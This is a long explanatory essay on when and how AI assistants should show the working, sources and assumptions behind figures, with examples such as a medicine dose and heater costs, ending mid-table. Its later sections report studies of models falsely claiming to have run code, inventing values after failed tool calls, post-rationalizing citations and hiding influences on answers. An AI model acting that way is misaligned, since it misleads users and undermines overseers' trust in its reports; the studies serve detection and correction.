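A wrong medicine dose can do so much harm that even a small doubt matters. If a family would count a wrong dose as a loss of $100,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error weighs as much in the formula as a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave an incorrect dose as an example of an "execution error", in which the model understands the task but gets it wrong. Its ways to limit the damage included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version no longer has that category and groups such errors under failures that originate with the model.

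Suppose a leaflet gives a dose of 10 mg per kilogram, a child weighs 18 kg and the medicine contains 120 mg in every 5 mL. The child needs 180 mg, or 7.5 mL. If the parent has a stronger version with 250 mg in every 5 mL, the same 7.5 mL contains 375 mg, more than double the dose. The assistant should state the weight and strength it used next to the answer so that the parent can check them against the scales and the bottle.

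The parent can't judge the 10 mg in the same way. If the assistant remembered that number instead of reading it in the leaflet, a tidy calculation might only make a wrong dose more convincing. The assistant should look the number up, or send the parent to the leaflet or a pharmacist, before it gives a volume. Some products now make looking it up easier. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a 24 November 2026 announcement about versions of OpenAI's models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. OpenAI adds that these models do not replace professional judgment.

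The market-size estimate resembles the piano tuners. Suppose someone plans to open a dog-grooming business in a city of 200,000 households. The assistant assumes that 40% of them own a dog, that a quarter of those owners pay for grooming, and that they do so five times a year at $80 a visit:

200,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 5 × $80 = $8 million

If only 15% of the owners pay and they come three times a year, the market is worth $2.9 million. If 35% pay and they come seven times a year, it is worth $15.7 million. A bare "$8 million" doesn't show that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. Even in a short reply, the assistant should give the range and volunteer the assumptions, because the user may know from competitors what a visit costs and how often customers return. The range also protects people who see the number later, such as a lender reading the business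 plan.

When an assistant speaks a figure aloud, the working takes more effort to follow than it does on a screen, because the listener can't skim a calculation or go back to the middle of it, and may be driving or cooking. For the heater, the assistant could say "about a hundred and eighty dollars, if you run it six hours a day", and then offer to put the calculation on the screen. This rounds the figure so that the listener can remember it, and keeps the one assumption the listener can correct. For a dose, the assistant should still say the weight and the strength aloud as well, and ask the user to read the label.

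A program that receives a figure does not read explanations. If an application expects a number and gets "about $184, assuming six hours a day", it may fail or extract the wrong digits. In the formula's terms, prose has only a drawback here, because it doesn't change how much the program relies on the figure. But a person may see the result later, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that a model cannot know whether such a person exists. Developers can address this by designing the format with separate fields for assumptions and sources. If there are no such fields, the application can keep the working in a log. The format should also let the model report that it has no reliable figure, because a model that has to return a number will return a guess.

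### Always, on request, or by stakes and doubt

Developers could avoid most of these judgments by making the assistant show its working every time. A model can follow that rule without estimating how likely it is to be wrong, and an evaluator can easily check whether the model followed it. The rule also protects users who wouldn't ask because they don't suspect a problem. It may be the best choice for a report that an auditor will check line by line.

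In ordinary conversation, always volunteering the working leads to replies that say too much. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand one another by assuming that speakers are cooperating and following certain maxims. One of his maxims, quantity, is that speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. Grice had doubts about "and no more", since extra information might only waste time. But he pointed out that it could also mislead, because listeners may assume the speaker had a reason for including it. If a runner asks for 26.2 miles in kilometres and an assistant adds the definition of a mile and a line of multiplication to "42.16 km", the runner may wonder whether the conversion is in dispute.

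The same maxim counts against saying too little. If a user is choosing between two loans and repaying early would make the other loan better, a reply that omits this is less informative than the conversation requires. Grice also discussed speakers who can't be as informative as the listener would like without claiming more than they know. They give a vaguer answer, and the listener infers that they can't be more precise. A user can make the same inference when an assistant estimates the grooming market at $3 million to $16 million, whereas "$8 million" would suggest that the assistant knows more than it does.

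Showing working only on request keeps replies short and leaves the choice to the user. It also fits OpenAI's recent move toward shorter replies. The release notes describe a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that aimed to reduce overly long replies, and Releasebot lists a 29 October update that made GPT-6 more concise for ChatGPT users on the free plan or the cheaper Go plan. Neither update was specifically about figures.

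But users can only ask if they know there is something to ask about. Nothing in "about $184" suggests that the assistant chose the hours itself, and the experiments on citations suggest that most people would not look even if there were a link.

If the user asks for the working later, the model may also have to reconstruct it. By then it may no longer have its hidden reasoning, so it writes an explanation that fits the figure already in the conversation. Six hours of heating a day for 120 days comes to 720 hours, but so does eight hours a day for 90 days. The model could give either as the basis for the $184, so the user might be checking an assumption it never used.

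KIberblick reports that OpenAI now expects its models to give full and correct answers to questions about how they used context. A model can do that reliably for a calculation only if the calculation was recorded. If an application saves the inputs and steps when the model calculates a figure, it can show the same record an hour later. A short reply with an audit trail is therefore reasonable, provided that the trail was saved at the time of the calculation. Working that the model volunteers may also misrepresent how it reached the figure, but the model normally still has access to its hidden reasoning when it writes that working.

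Deciding by stakes and doubt fits the formula best and gives sensible results in the six cases. Its main weakness is that it relies on the assistant's judgment, and an assistant can be badly wrong about its own error rate. If it underestimates that rate, it may leave out the working when the user most needs a warning. Suppose showing the working would reduce the chance that a user relies on a wrong figure from 0.8 to 0.6, and leave reliance on right figures unchanged. If relying on a wrong figure loses the user $1,000 and the true error rate is one in ten, showing the working has a benefit of $20. An assistant that estimated its error rate at one in 200 would calculate a benefit of only $1, less than the $2 cost of reading, and leave the working out.

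Once users learn that the assistant mentions assumptions when they matter, they may take a bare figure as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. If the assistant then overlooks a doubt, the omission misleads them more than it would if the assistant never volunteered anything.

Developers can reduce both problems by basing the decision less on the model's confidence and more on facts in the record of tool calls, such as whether a search supplied the price. They can also measure how often each kind of figure is wrong and use that rate for p. The 4% that Nguyen and Bagci found for research agents is one such rate, though it would not apply to household prices.

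In conversation, an assistant should therefore decide by default whether to volunteer its working based on the stakes and how unsure it is, and save a record for users who ask for more. High stakes should be enough on their own, because an assistant can be confident and have a good source and still be wrong. A rule based only on guesses and missing sources would have missed GPT-6 Astra's mistake about Point72's shares, because the model had copied that number from the right filing.

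## Choosing which inputs, steps and assumptions to show

Once an assistant has decided to show some working, it should show the least that lets the reader check the figure. For most everyday figures, that fits in two or three sentences. The assistant can put them together in this order:

1. State the answer.
2. Name the inputs that the user did not supply.
3. Give the formula in one line.
4. Flag the decisive assumption.
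5. Leave out any step that the reader could redo.

For the heater user with the $250 limit, the reply might be:

> Running it would cost about $184 for the winter. I assumed six hours a day for 120 days at 17 cents per kWh, roughly the average for US homes in 2025 (1.5 × 6 × 120 × 0.17). The cost would pass $250 at a little over eight hours a day.

The answer comes first because some readers stop there. In its 2015 directive *Analytic Standards*, better known as ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also tells US intelligence analysts to put a clear main message up front.

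The user knows the heater's power rating, so the reply need only repeat it in the formula, where a misread label would show up. The user can't know which hours, season and price the assistant chose unless the reply states them. An input from the user needs a comment only if it looks wrong. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (ASOP 41, 2010) has a similar rule for actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. They must disclose when an assumption someone else chose conflicts significantly with what they consider reasonable. If the heater user asks for the cost at 5 cents per kWh, the assistant should answer $54 and add that the average US home pays more than three times that price.

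With the formula, the user can replace six hours with nine and get a new answer. The formula can leave out the intermediate result of 1,080 kWh unless the user has something to compare it with. Over four months, 1,080 kWh is 270 kWh a month, which a user could compare with the total on an electricity bill.

Readers can redo a multiplication or convert watts to kilowatts, but they can't check a choice they don't know about. In the example from the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, a model divided a company's cash flow by the wrong category of revenue. The division itself was correct, so showing it would not have helped a reader find the mistake, but naming the category would have.

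### Finding the assumption that matters most

The assistant needs a reason to flag the hours in the heater reply rather than the days or the price, and *sensitivity analysis* provides one. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish this method, which identifies the inputs responsible for a result's uncertainty, from *uncertainty analysis*, which estimates how uncertain the result is.

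The simplest method is to change one uncertain input at a time. The assistant calculates the answer using a plausible low value and then a plausible high value for that input, keeping the others at their original values.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Cost over that range | Difference | Cost reaches $250 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a day | 6 | 4 to 8 | $122.40 to $244.80 | $122.40 | 8.2 hours |
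| Days | 120 | 90 to 150 | $137.70 to $229.50 | $91.80 | 163 days |
| Price per kWh | $0.17 | $0.14 to $0.20 | $151.20 to $216.00 | $64.80 | $0.231 |

The hours make the largest difference, so the assistant should mention them first. Saltelli and colleagues say one reason people like changing a single input at a time is that any change in the answer must come from that input. The method also produces statements that a user can follow without training, such as "at eight hours a day it would cost about $245".

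The last column contains switching values. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to judging public spending proposals, defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. Officials must calculate them for at least the option they prefer. An assumption is decisive if its switching value lies within its plausible range. For a user with a known limit, the switching value is often more useful than a range of costs, because the user only has to judge whether eight hours a day is likely.

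The heater formula only multiplies its three inputs, so any one of them would have to rise by the same 36% to bring the cost to $250. If the assistant changed every input by the same percentage, it would find them equally important, so the ranking in the table comes entirely from the inputs' ranges. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) criticise a common chart, the spider diagram, because it applies the same percentage changes to every input, which is rarely realistic.

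The assistant therefore has to choose the ranges carefully. A range of $0.14 to $0.20 is too narrow if the user might live in New England, where the forecast is about 30 cents. At $0.30 the heater costs $324, and the price replaces the hours at the top of the table. An assistant that doesn't know where the user lives should look at regional prices before deciding what to flag. Saltelli and colleagues also pass on a warning that modellers may adjust their ranges because an honest result can be inconveniently wide.

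In a calculation with 20 inputs, the same analysis helps the assistant decide what to leave out. Analysts find the inputs that barely affect the result and hold them constant, which they call *factor fixing*. An assistant can leave such inputs out of the reply and keep them in the saved record.

### When inputs move together

None of the costs in the table reaches $250, so the user might conclude that the heater is safely within budget. But the hours and the price could both be higher than the assistant assumed:

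| | $0.14 per kWh | $0.17 per kWh | $0.20 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 hours a day** | $100.80 | $122.40 | $144.00 |
| **6 hours a day** | $151.20 | $183.60 | $216.00 |
| **8 hours a day** | $201.60 | $244.80 | $288.00 |

Changing one input at a time covers only the middle row and the middle column, so it misses the only cost above $250, which is in a corner. With all three inputs at their high values, the heater costs $360. Adding up the three separate increases would give only $323, because the inputs are multiplied and each increase also enlarges the others.

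Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the combinations of three inputs as a cube. Changing one input at a time stays inside a sphere that touches the middle of each face and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent shape fills only 0.25% of the space.

How much the corners matter depends on whether the inputs tend to move together. If they are unrelated, one may be too high while another is too low, and the errors partly cancel. The usual formula for combining them comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide to measurement uncertainty known as the GUM. Suppose the assumed hours are typically off by a third and the days by a quarter. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error in the cost is

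√((1/3)² + (1/4)²) = 5/12, or about $77

But a cold winter makes people run a heater for more hours a day and on more days. If the two errors always moved together, they would add up to 7/12, or about $107. The formula is an approximation that works best for small errors, so these amounts are rough. BIPM's *JCGM Publications*, the official list of such guides, includes a 2026 GUM amendment on nonlinear models.

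The assistant can spare the user this mathematics by combining the linked inputs into two scenarios: about $92 in a mild winter (four hours a day for 90 days) and about $306 in a cold one (eight hours a day for 150 days). Kozlova and Yeomans point out that scenarios don't show which input caused the difference. That is a drawback for an analyst, but someone deciding whether to buy a heater mostly wants to know what a cold winter would cost.

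Sensitivity analysis also misses any assumption that isn't in the formula. For example, no number in 1.5 × 6 × 120 × 0.17 represents the thermostat, which could halve the cost to about $92. The user with the $250 limit can ignore the thermostat because it only makes the heater cheaper to run, but it could change the decision of someone comparing the heater with another that costs $120 a winter to run. The assistant should therefore list its assumptions in words before changing any numbers.

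Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed more than 100 papers on investment models and found that researchers relied far too heavily on changing one input at a time. They recommend global methods, which vary all the inputs at once, usually across many random combinations. An assistant with a code interpreter could easily do this for the heater, but it would first have to decide how likely each number of hours is for this user, and it has no data on that. HM Treasury warns that estimating the probabilities of scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy". For a household figure, it is usually enough to vary the inputs one at a time to rank them, then try the top two at their unfavourable ends together. If only the combination changes the decision, the assistant should mention both inputs.

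### Units, dates, definitions and rounding

A reply can name the right inputs and still mislead if it describes them carelessly.

| Detail | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "The heater uses 1.5 kW a day." | "The heater draws 1.5 kW, so it uses 9 kWh in six hours." |
| Date | "US homes pay 17.29 cents per kWh." | "US homes paid an estimated 17.29 cents per kWh in 2025." |
| Definition | "The average US price was 14.87 cents in August 2026." | "The average price for US homes was 18.16 cents in August 2026." |
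| Rounding | "It costs about $2 a day, so $240 for 120 days." | "It costs $1.53 a day, so about $184 for 120 days." |
| False precision | "It will cost $183.60." | "It will cost about $180 if you run it six hours a day." |

The assistant should show units on the inputs as well as the answer. A reader who sees "1.5 kW × 6 hours a day × 120 days × $0.17 per kWh" can check that multiplying kilowatts by hours gives kilowatt-hours and that the result is in dollars. A short reply can leave the units out of the formula if the sentence before it gives them.

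The assistant should give the date the figure describes, not the day it looked the figure up. ASOP 41 similarly requires an "information date", which shows the client how recent the information behind the actuary's findings is.

An assistant should round only at the end of a calculation. Rounding $1.53 to $2 before multiplying by 120 adds more than $56 to the cost. Rounding can also hide a difference that matters. In the loan comparison, interest of $3,199 and $2,988 would both become $3,000, hiding the $211 saving. An assistant also shouldn't round $254 to "about $250" for a user whose limit is $250, and it should give a medicine dose to the precision that the measuring device can show.

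False precision is harder to avoid because the digits may all be correct. The formula gives exactly $183.60, but a user might think the assistant knows the cost to within a few cents. Under the GUM, laboratories normally state an uncertainty to at most two digits and round the result to match. If the typical error in the heater's cost is $77, a laboratory could report $184 ± $77. An assistant that writes only "$184" doesn't show this uncertainty, so it should round further, to "about $180".

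If the reply includes the formula, though, the reader may multiply it out, get $183.60 and wonder why the assistant wrote $180. "About $184" is then better, with the assumed hours next to it to show that they are the uncertain part.

### Three layouts of the same answer

The assistant could give the heater answer in one sentence:

> About $180 for the winter if you run it six hours a day, and more than $250 if you run it over eight.

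It could also use a short table:

| Item | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.5 kW | Your label |
| Daily use | 6 hours | My assumption; check this first |
| Season | 120 days | My assumption |
| Electricity price | $0.17 per kWh | Average for US homes, 2025 |
| **Winter cost** | **About $184** | 1.5 × 6 × 120 × 0.17 |

Or it could write a summary, with the rest behind a button:

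> About $184 for the winter if you run it six hours a day, and more than $250 if you run it over eight. **Show calculation**

The button would open the table, along with the price's source and the costs at four and eight hours.

The sentence suits a quick question or a spoken reply. It has room for one or perhaps two assumptions, which stay with the figure if the user copies the sentence into a message. But it doesn't mention the electricity price, so a user in New England would have no reason to question it.

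The table makes it easy to see which inputs the assistant assumed, and a user can correct several at once. ODNI recommends tables when they convey information better than text does. But a table takes up more of the screen and gives every row equal prominence, so the assistant has to tell the reader to check the daily use first. A table may also make a guess look like a measurement, although none of the experiments on trust compared a table with a sentence.

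A summary with a button keeps the reply short without discarding the detail. Most people won't press the button, judging by how few clicked on sources or used Pista's formula display in the experiments, so the visible part has to include anything that could change the decision. If it does, and the application supports the button, this is the best default for a written reply. The table is better when the user has to correct several inputs.

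### What professional standards assume about the reader

Actuaries, intelligence analysts and measurement laboratories all have written rules about showing their work. An assistant can use something from each set, but the rules were meant for better-informed readers.

ASOP 41 requires an actuary to identify the methods, procedures, assumptions and data clearly enough for another actuary in the same field to judge whether the work is reasonable. The heater formula would meet a similar standard for an energy engineer, who would notice a doubtful price or ask about the thermostat, but a homeowner may do neither.

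ASOP 41 also makes the actuary who issues a report responsible for any assumption the report does not assign to someone else. An assistant has no professional licence to lose, so if it doesn't say whose assumption it used, the user is just left guessing. Short labels such as "you said" and "I assumed" help.

Actuaries may leave out some required content when circumstances limit what they can include. They must be ready to justify the omission and should consider keeping the supporting information. The board cautions that a shortened report may not be appropriate if many people will see it. Actuaries usually know who their intended readers are, but an assistant can't tell whether a user will paste its answer into a business plan. That is another reason to put the decisive assumption in the same sentence as the figure.

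The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2024) would require actuaries who disclaim responsibility for another party's assumption to say whether they found it reasonable, found that it conflicted with their own judgment, or could not judge it. An assistant could use the same three options to describe a user's inputs. The board has since issued a third draft, with comments due by 1 June 2026, and its *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* lists the draft as not yet adopted.

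ICD 203 comes closest to the idea of a decisive assumption. It says analysts must state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and must explain what follows if it is wrong. The six hours are the linchpin of the heater estimate, and the 120 days fill a gap. Where appropriate, analysts should also name signs that would change their judgment. The assistant could say that if the heater adds more than about $60 to a monthly bill, the four-month cost will likely pass $250. The user can check the bill for this without understanding the calculation.

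The directive's fixed terms for probability are less useful to an assistant. ODNI tells analysts to use "likely" for 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%, but a user who has never seen that scale can't work out the numbers from the words. An assistant can instead state the figure and the condition it depends on, as in "More than $250 if you run it over eight hours a day."

The GUM recommends the most detail. A full report includes every input with its uncertainty, how the laboratory obtained it, and the formula that connects the inputs. Laboratories should err on the side of including too much information. This detail is useful to another laboratory that may have to repeat the measurement, but in a reply about a heater it would make the hours of use hard to find.

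However, the GUM also contains a test that works for ordinary readers, which is whether the report gives enough information for someone to update the result when new data become available. The heater reply passes because a user who runs the heater for nine hours a day can change one number and get $275.40. The user only has to know one input better than the assistant does, and doesn't have to judge whether the whole estimate is reasonable. The test helps less when the reader can't improve on the doubtful input, as with the 10 mg per kilogram in the medicine dose.

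## Linking each figure to its source and its calculation

"I assumed six hours a day for 120 days at 17 cents per kWh" reads like an account of what the assistant did. But nothing forces that sentence to match what happened. The working is a record only if the application saved each part when it happened and the reply draws on what it saved. For the heater, the record could look like this:

| Item | Value | Provenance | What the application saved |
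|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.5 kW | The user | The message that gives the rating on the label |
| Daily use | 6 hours | A guess | A note that the model assumed it |
| Season | 120 days | A guess | A note that the model assumed it |
| Price | $0.17 per kWh | A retrieved document | The page with the figure 17.29 cents, its address and the date of the search |
| Cost | $183.60 | A tool | The line 1.5 × 6 × 120 × 0.17 and the interpreter's output, 183.6 |

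### Citations that exist, support the claim or reflect what the model used

Suppose the reply links the 17 cents to a page. A reader who clicks the link will find out if the page never existed, and one who reads the page will find out if it gives only the price for factories. But neither can tell whether the model remembered 17 cents and then attached a page that happens to agree.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that matches, the paper calls this *post-rationalization*, though the citation may still be correct.

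A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to check the price. But if the reader takes the link as a sign that the assistant looked the price up, it also matters whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the assistant took the price from that page. A model that recalls a price from memory and then searches for a source can keep finding old pages that match long after prices have risen.

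Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model built to answer questions from documents. They noted which passages the model cited, copied a few words of its answer into a different passage and asked again. A stray phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage doesn't support the answer, so the model should not have cited the passage for it. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

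Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. When they added words in this way to relevant passages that the model had not cited, it then cited those passages for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

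Khan and Bhuyan also ran a comparison without the planted words, which the original test lacked. When they planted words in a passage that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, the new answer cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model cited. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages is therefore hard to interpret. Their 57% doesn't have this problem, but the two tests used different models and counting rules, so the lower rates in the later test don't show that models have improved.

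A model can also leave out something that did affect its answer, such as the neighbour's heating bill. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions together with an answer suggested by the user, then asked the same questions four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion and at most once in the four other attempts. Although instructed to name any supplied information that their answer depended on, nine of the eleven leading models tested each acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. If a user mentions that the neighbour paid $184, a reply that doesn't mention the neighbour is weak evidence that the model ignored the remark.

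### How accurate citations are

An early audit of AI search engines (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Later studies have found that assistants are much better at providing links that work than at citing pages that support their claims.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses in answers from ten older models and research agents. A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then gave three models a small program that checks whether a link works. The share of failing addresses fell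 from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and for the other two models it also fell below 1%. Developers can therefore prevent most invented links with a simple link checker.

Unsupported claims are a harder problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and checked each cited claim against its page. The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced these results:

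| Test | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | 94% | 100% |
| The page is about the right topic | 81% | 96% |
| The page supports the claim | 39% | 77% |

Support also fell when the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources.

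An AI judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain, so these percentages do not measure how many claims were false. The software also assumed that a citation covered all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which may be more than the citation was meant to support.

An answer can be right even though its citations don't support it, and this seems to be common in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports on 1,609 factual questions. The overviews answered 91% correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the passages they linked to. The sources supported 67% of individual claims. An overview contained three claims on average, so even a modest rate of unsupported claims leaves a large share of overviews without full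 support. Oumi sells tools for this kind of checking. It also compared claims only with the linked passages, so text elsewhere on a page may have supported some of the claims it counted as unsupported.

A more accurate model does not necessarily cite its sources better. Webb also compared answers to 158 questions before and after Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of answers that were correct and contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

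Assistants show a similar weakness on news questions. In October 2025, the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reported that 45% of assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, most often with sourcing. On the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in an earlier study to 37%. None of these studies covers the leading models at the end of 2026, so current rates may be better.

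*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where citations go wrong in three research systems. In each, several AI agents search, take notes and pass them to a main agent, which writes the report. Mistakes were least common in steps that handled a single document. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the snippets taken from individual pages had a problem, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries that combined all the pages from a search. The main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the main agent's errors were statements that its notes did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

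This suggests that an assistant should attach the source when it copies a number from a page, because it may have mixed that number with others by the time it writes the reply. Hirsch and colleagues similarly told the main agent not to use information without a citation, and gave it the original snippets instead of other agents' notes. These two changes raised the share of claims supported by their cited sources by 5%, without making the reports worse.

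### Why a derived figure needs sources for its inputs

The $183.60 cost of running this user's heater depends on a particular power rating, price and pattern of use, so no web page gives that figure. If the assistant puts its link after "about $184", a reader who opens the page will not find that number. The citation would also fail the test that Onweller and colleagues used, even though the answer is right. The assistant should put the link next to "17 cents per kWh" and show the formula for the cost, with a source or label for each input.

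If an assistant instead searched for a page that contains "$184", it would probably find the price of something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond fabrication* how misleading such matches can be. They hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

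Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the description of each possible source. It confirmed 85 claims, only about a quarter of those it checked, and people judged that 78 of the 85 could be traced to the right result. Most of the claims it did not confirm were traceable too, so an application that uses such a checker should present an unconfirmed number as unconfirmed, not as false.

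Recording a number's source when the number first appears is easier than reconstructing the link later. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from large databases and cites the query behind each number. One author checked 50 numbers. The queries fetched the right data in 94% of cases, and the author was unsure about the rest. But only 86% of the numbers correctly reflected the table the query returned. A link to the right query therefore doesn't guarantee that the model copied the result correctly.

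### Steps, summaries and logs

An assistant can support the multiplication behind the $183.60 in three ways, and each lets the reader check something different.

| What the reader sees | What the reader can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Steps written as text | Whether the inputs lead to the answer | Whether the model reached the answer that way |
| A summary of the hidden reasoning | Whether the summary mentions a doubt or influence that the reply leaves out | What the summary omits, and whether the reasoning produced the answer |
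| Code and its output, saved in a log | Which calculation ran and what it returned | Why the model chose those inputs |

A summary of the hidden reasoning might mention that the model compared four hours with eight, or that it noticed the neighbour's bill. But the reader can't rerun the reasoning, and the model that wrote the summary may have left out the important part. The reply may contain even less. Zhou, Sang and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user's suggestion had influenced it, then scored how well it separated influential suggestions from others. Guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect model would score 1. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final answers. Someone auditing a figure should therefore check the summary if one is available, but shouldn't treat a summary that mentions no influence as proof that there was none.

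With a log, the reader can see the exact line the interpreter received, rerun it and compare the output with the reply. This reveals when the model ran the right calculation but wrote the wrong result.

Running code can also make the answer more accurate. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a sample of 200 school maths problems. It solved 95% of them whether it worked in text or wrote code for a computer to run. When the problems contained numbers of up to seven digits, it solved 64.0% with text and 79.5% with code. Today's models are far better at mathematics than GPT-4, so for a calculation as short as the heater's, the main reason to run code is that it leaves a log.

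### Claims to have used a tool

A model can write "I ran this in Python" without having run anything. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it had run code when it had no way to do so. Halstead and Westover describe a similar problem in the smaller o3-mini, which they asked to carry out an algorithm exactly as written.

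Later measurements show that the software around a model can contribute to such claims. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs from 13 models and found that the share with invented tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5%. In 469 of the runs, a commercial model finished without a tool call. In 462 of these, it had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The software gave priority to the final answer, so the run ended before the tool could start, and the user received the result the model had predicted. Developers can avoid this by making the model wait after each request. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls.

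Even when the tool runs, it may return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for facts such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call a tool, which always returned an unusable result. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either gave a value that the result did not support or invented a reason for refusing.

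When the tool reported a failure, the model almost always admitted it. With the researchers' main instructions, the model never misled the user when the tool returned an error or timed out, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported "ok" but had replaced the value with the word "REDACTED". Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. That cut the overall rate of misleading answers from 14.1% to 0.87%.

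The heater's price could go wrong in the same way. If the search reports success but returns an empty page, the model may fill in the 17 cents from memory and present it as looked up. The application should report an empty result to the model as a failure. It should also use the log to add labels such as "looked up" and "calculated" itself, so that no label describes a step that didn't happen.

### SymGen: writing field names in place of numbers

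SymGen, the method that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids copying errors by having the model write the name of a number and letting a program fill in the value. For the heater it would work like this:

1. The application stores the data in named fields, such as *power* (1.5), *hours* (6), *days* (120) and *price* (0.17).
2. The model writes its reply with field names where the numbers should go. For the cost, it writes the expression *power × hours × days × price*.
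3. An ordinary program replaces each name with its value and works out the expression, which gives 183.6.
4. The display links each number to the fields behind it. A reader who points at the cost sees the four inputs.

The model never types "0.17" or "183.60", so it can't mistype them, but it can still name the wrong field. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write summaries of basketball games from tables of statistics, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field. They also tried a simpler method, in which a program searches the table for each number after the model has written it. That method was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number can appear in many places, such as when a player has 10 points and 10 rebounds.

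In a test with 60 people, readers of summaries with these links took 20% less time to decide whether a summary contained an error. They were no better at finding the errors, although they felt about 5% more confident in their decisions. The planted errors were references to the wrong field, so the link led to a real value in the table, and readers had to notice that it was the wrong value for the sentence.

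SymGen also depends on what data the fields contain. If the application stores only the price and the power rating, the model has to supply the hours and the days. It can create new fields for them, but those links then lead only to numbers the model chose.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers: checking before display

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the model writes the numbers itself, and a separate program checks them before they appear on the screen. The program compares each number with a *claim*, a structured entry that holds an identifier, the quantity, place, period, value and unit, and details such as the dataset version.

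The heater's electricity price would pass through the system as follows:

1. The application requests the price from a data service and receives a claim: average residential electricity price, United States, 2025, 17.29 cents per kWh.
2. The model writes its reply and puts a tag around "$0.17" that contains the claim's identifier.
3. The checking program finds the claim, converts $0.17 to 17 cents and compares it with 17.29.
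4. If the number passes, the display marks it as verified and shows where it came from. If it fails, the display adds a warning. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

The model can't award itself a mark by writing "verified" or a tick, because the display ignores such text. Whether $0.17 passes depends on the rule that the developer has chosen:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
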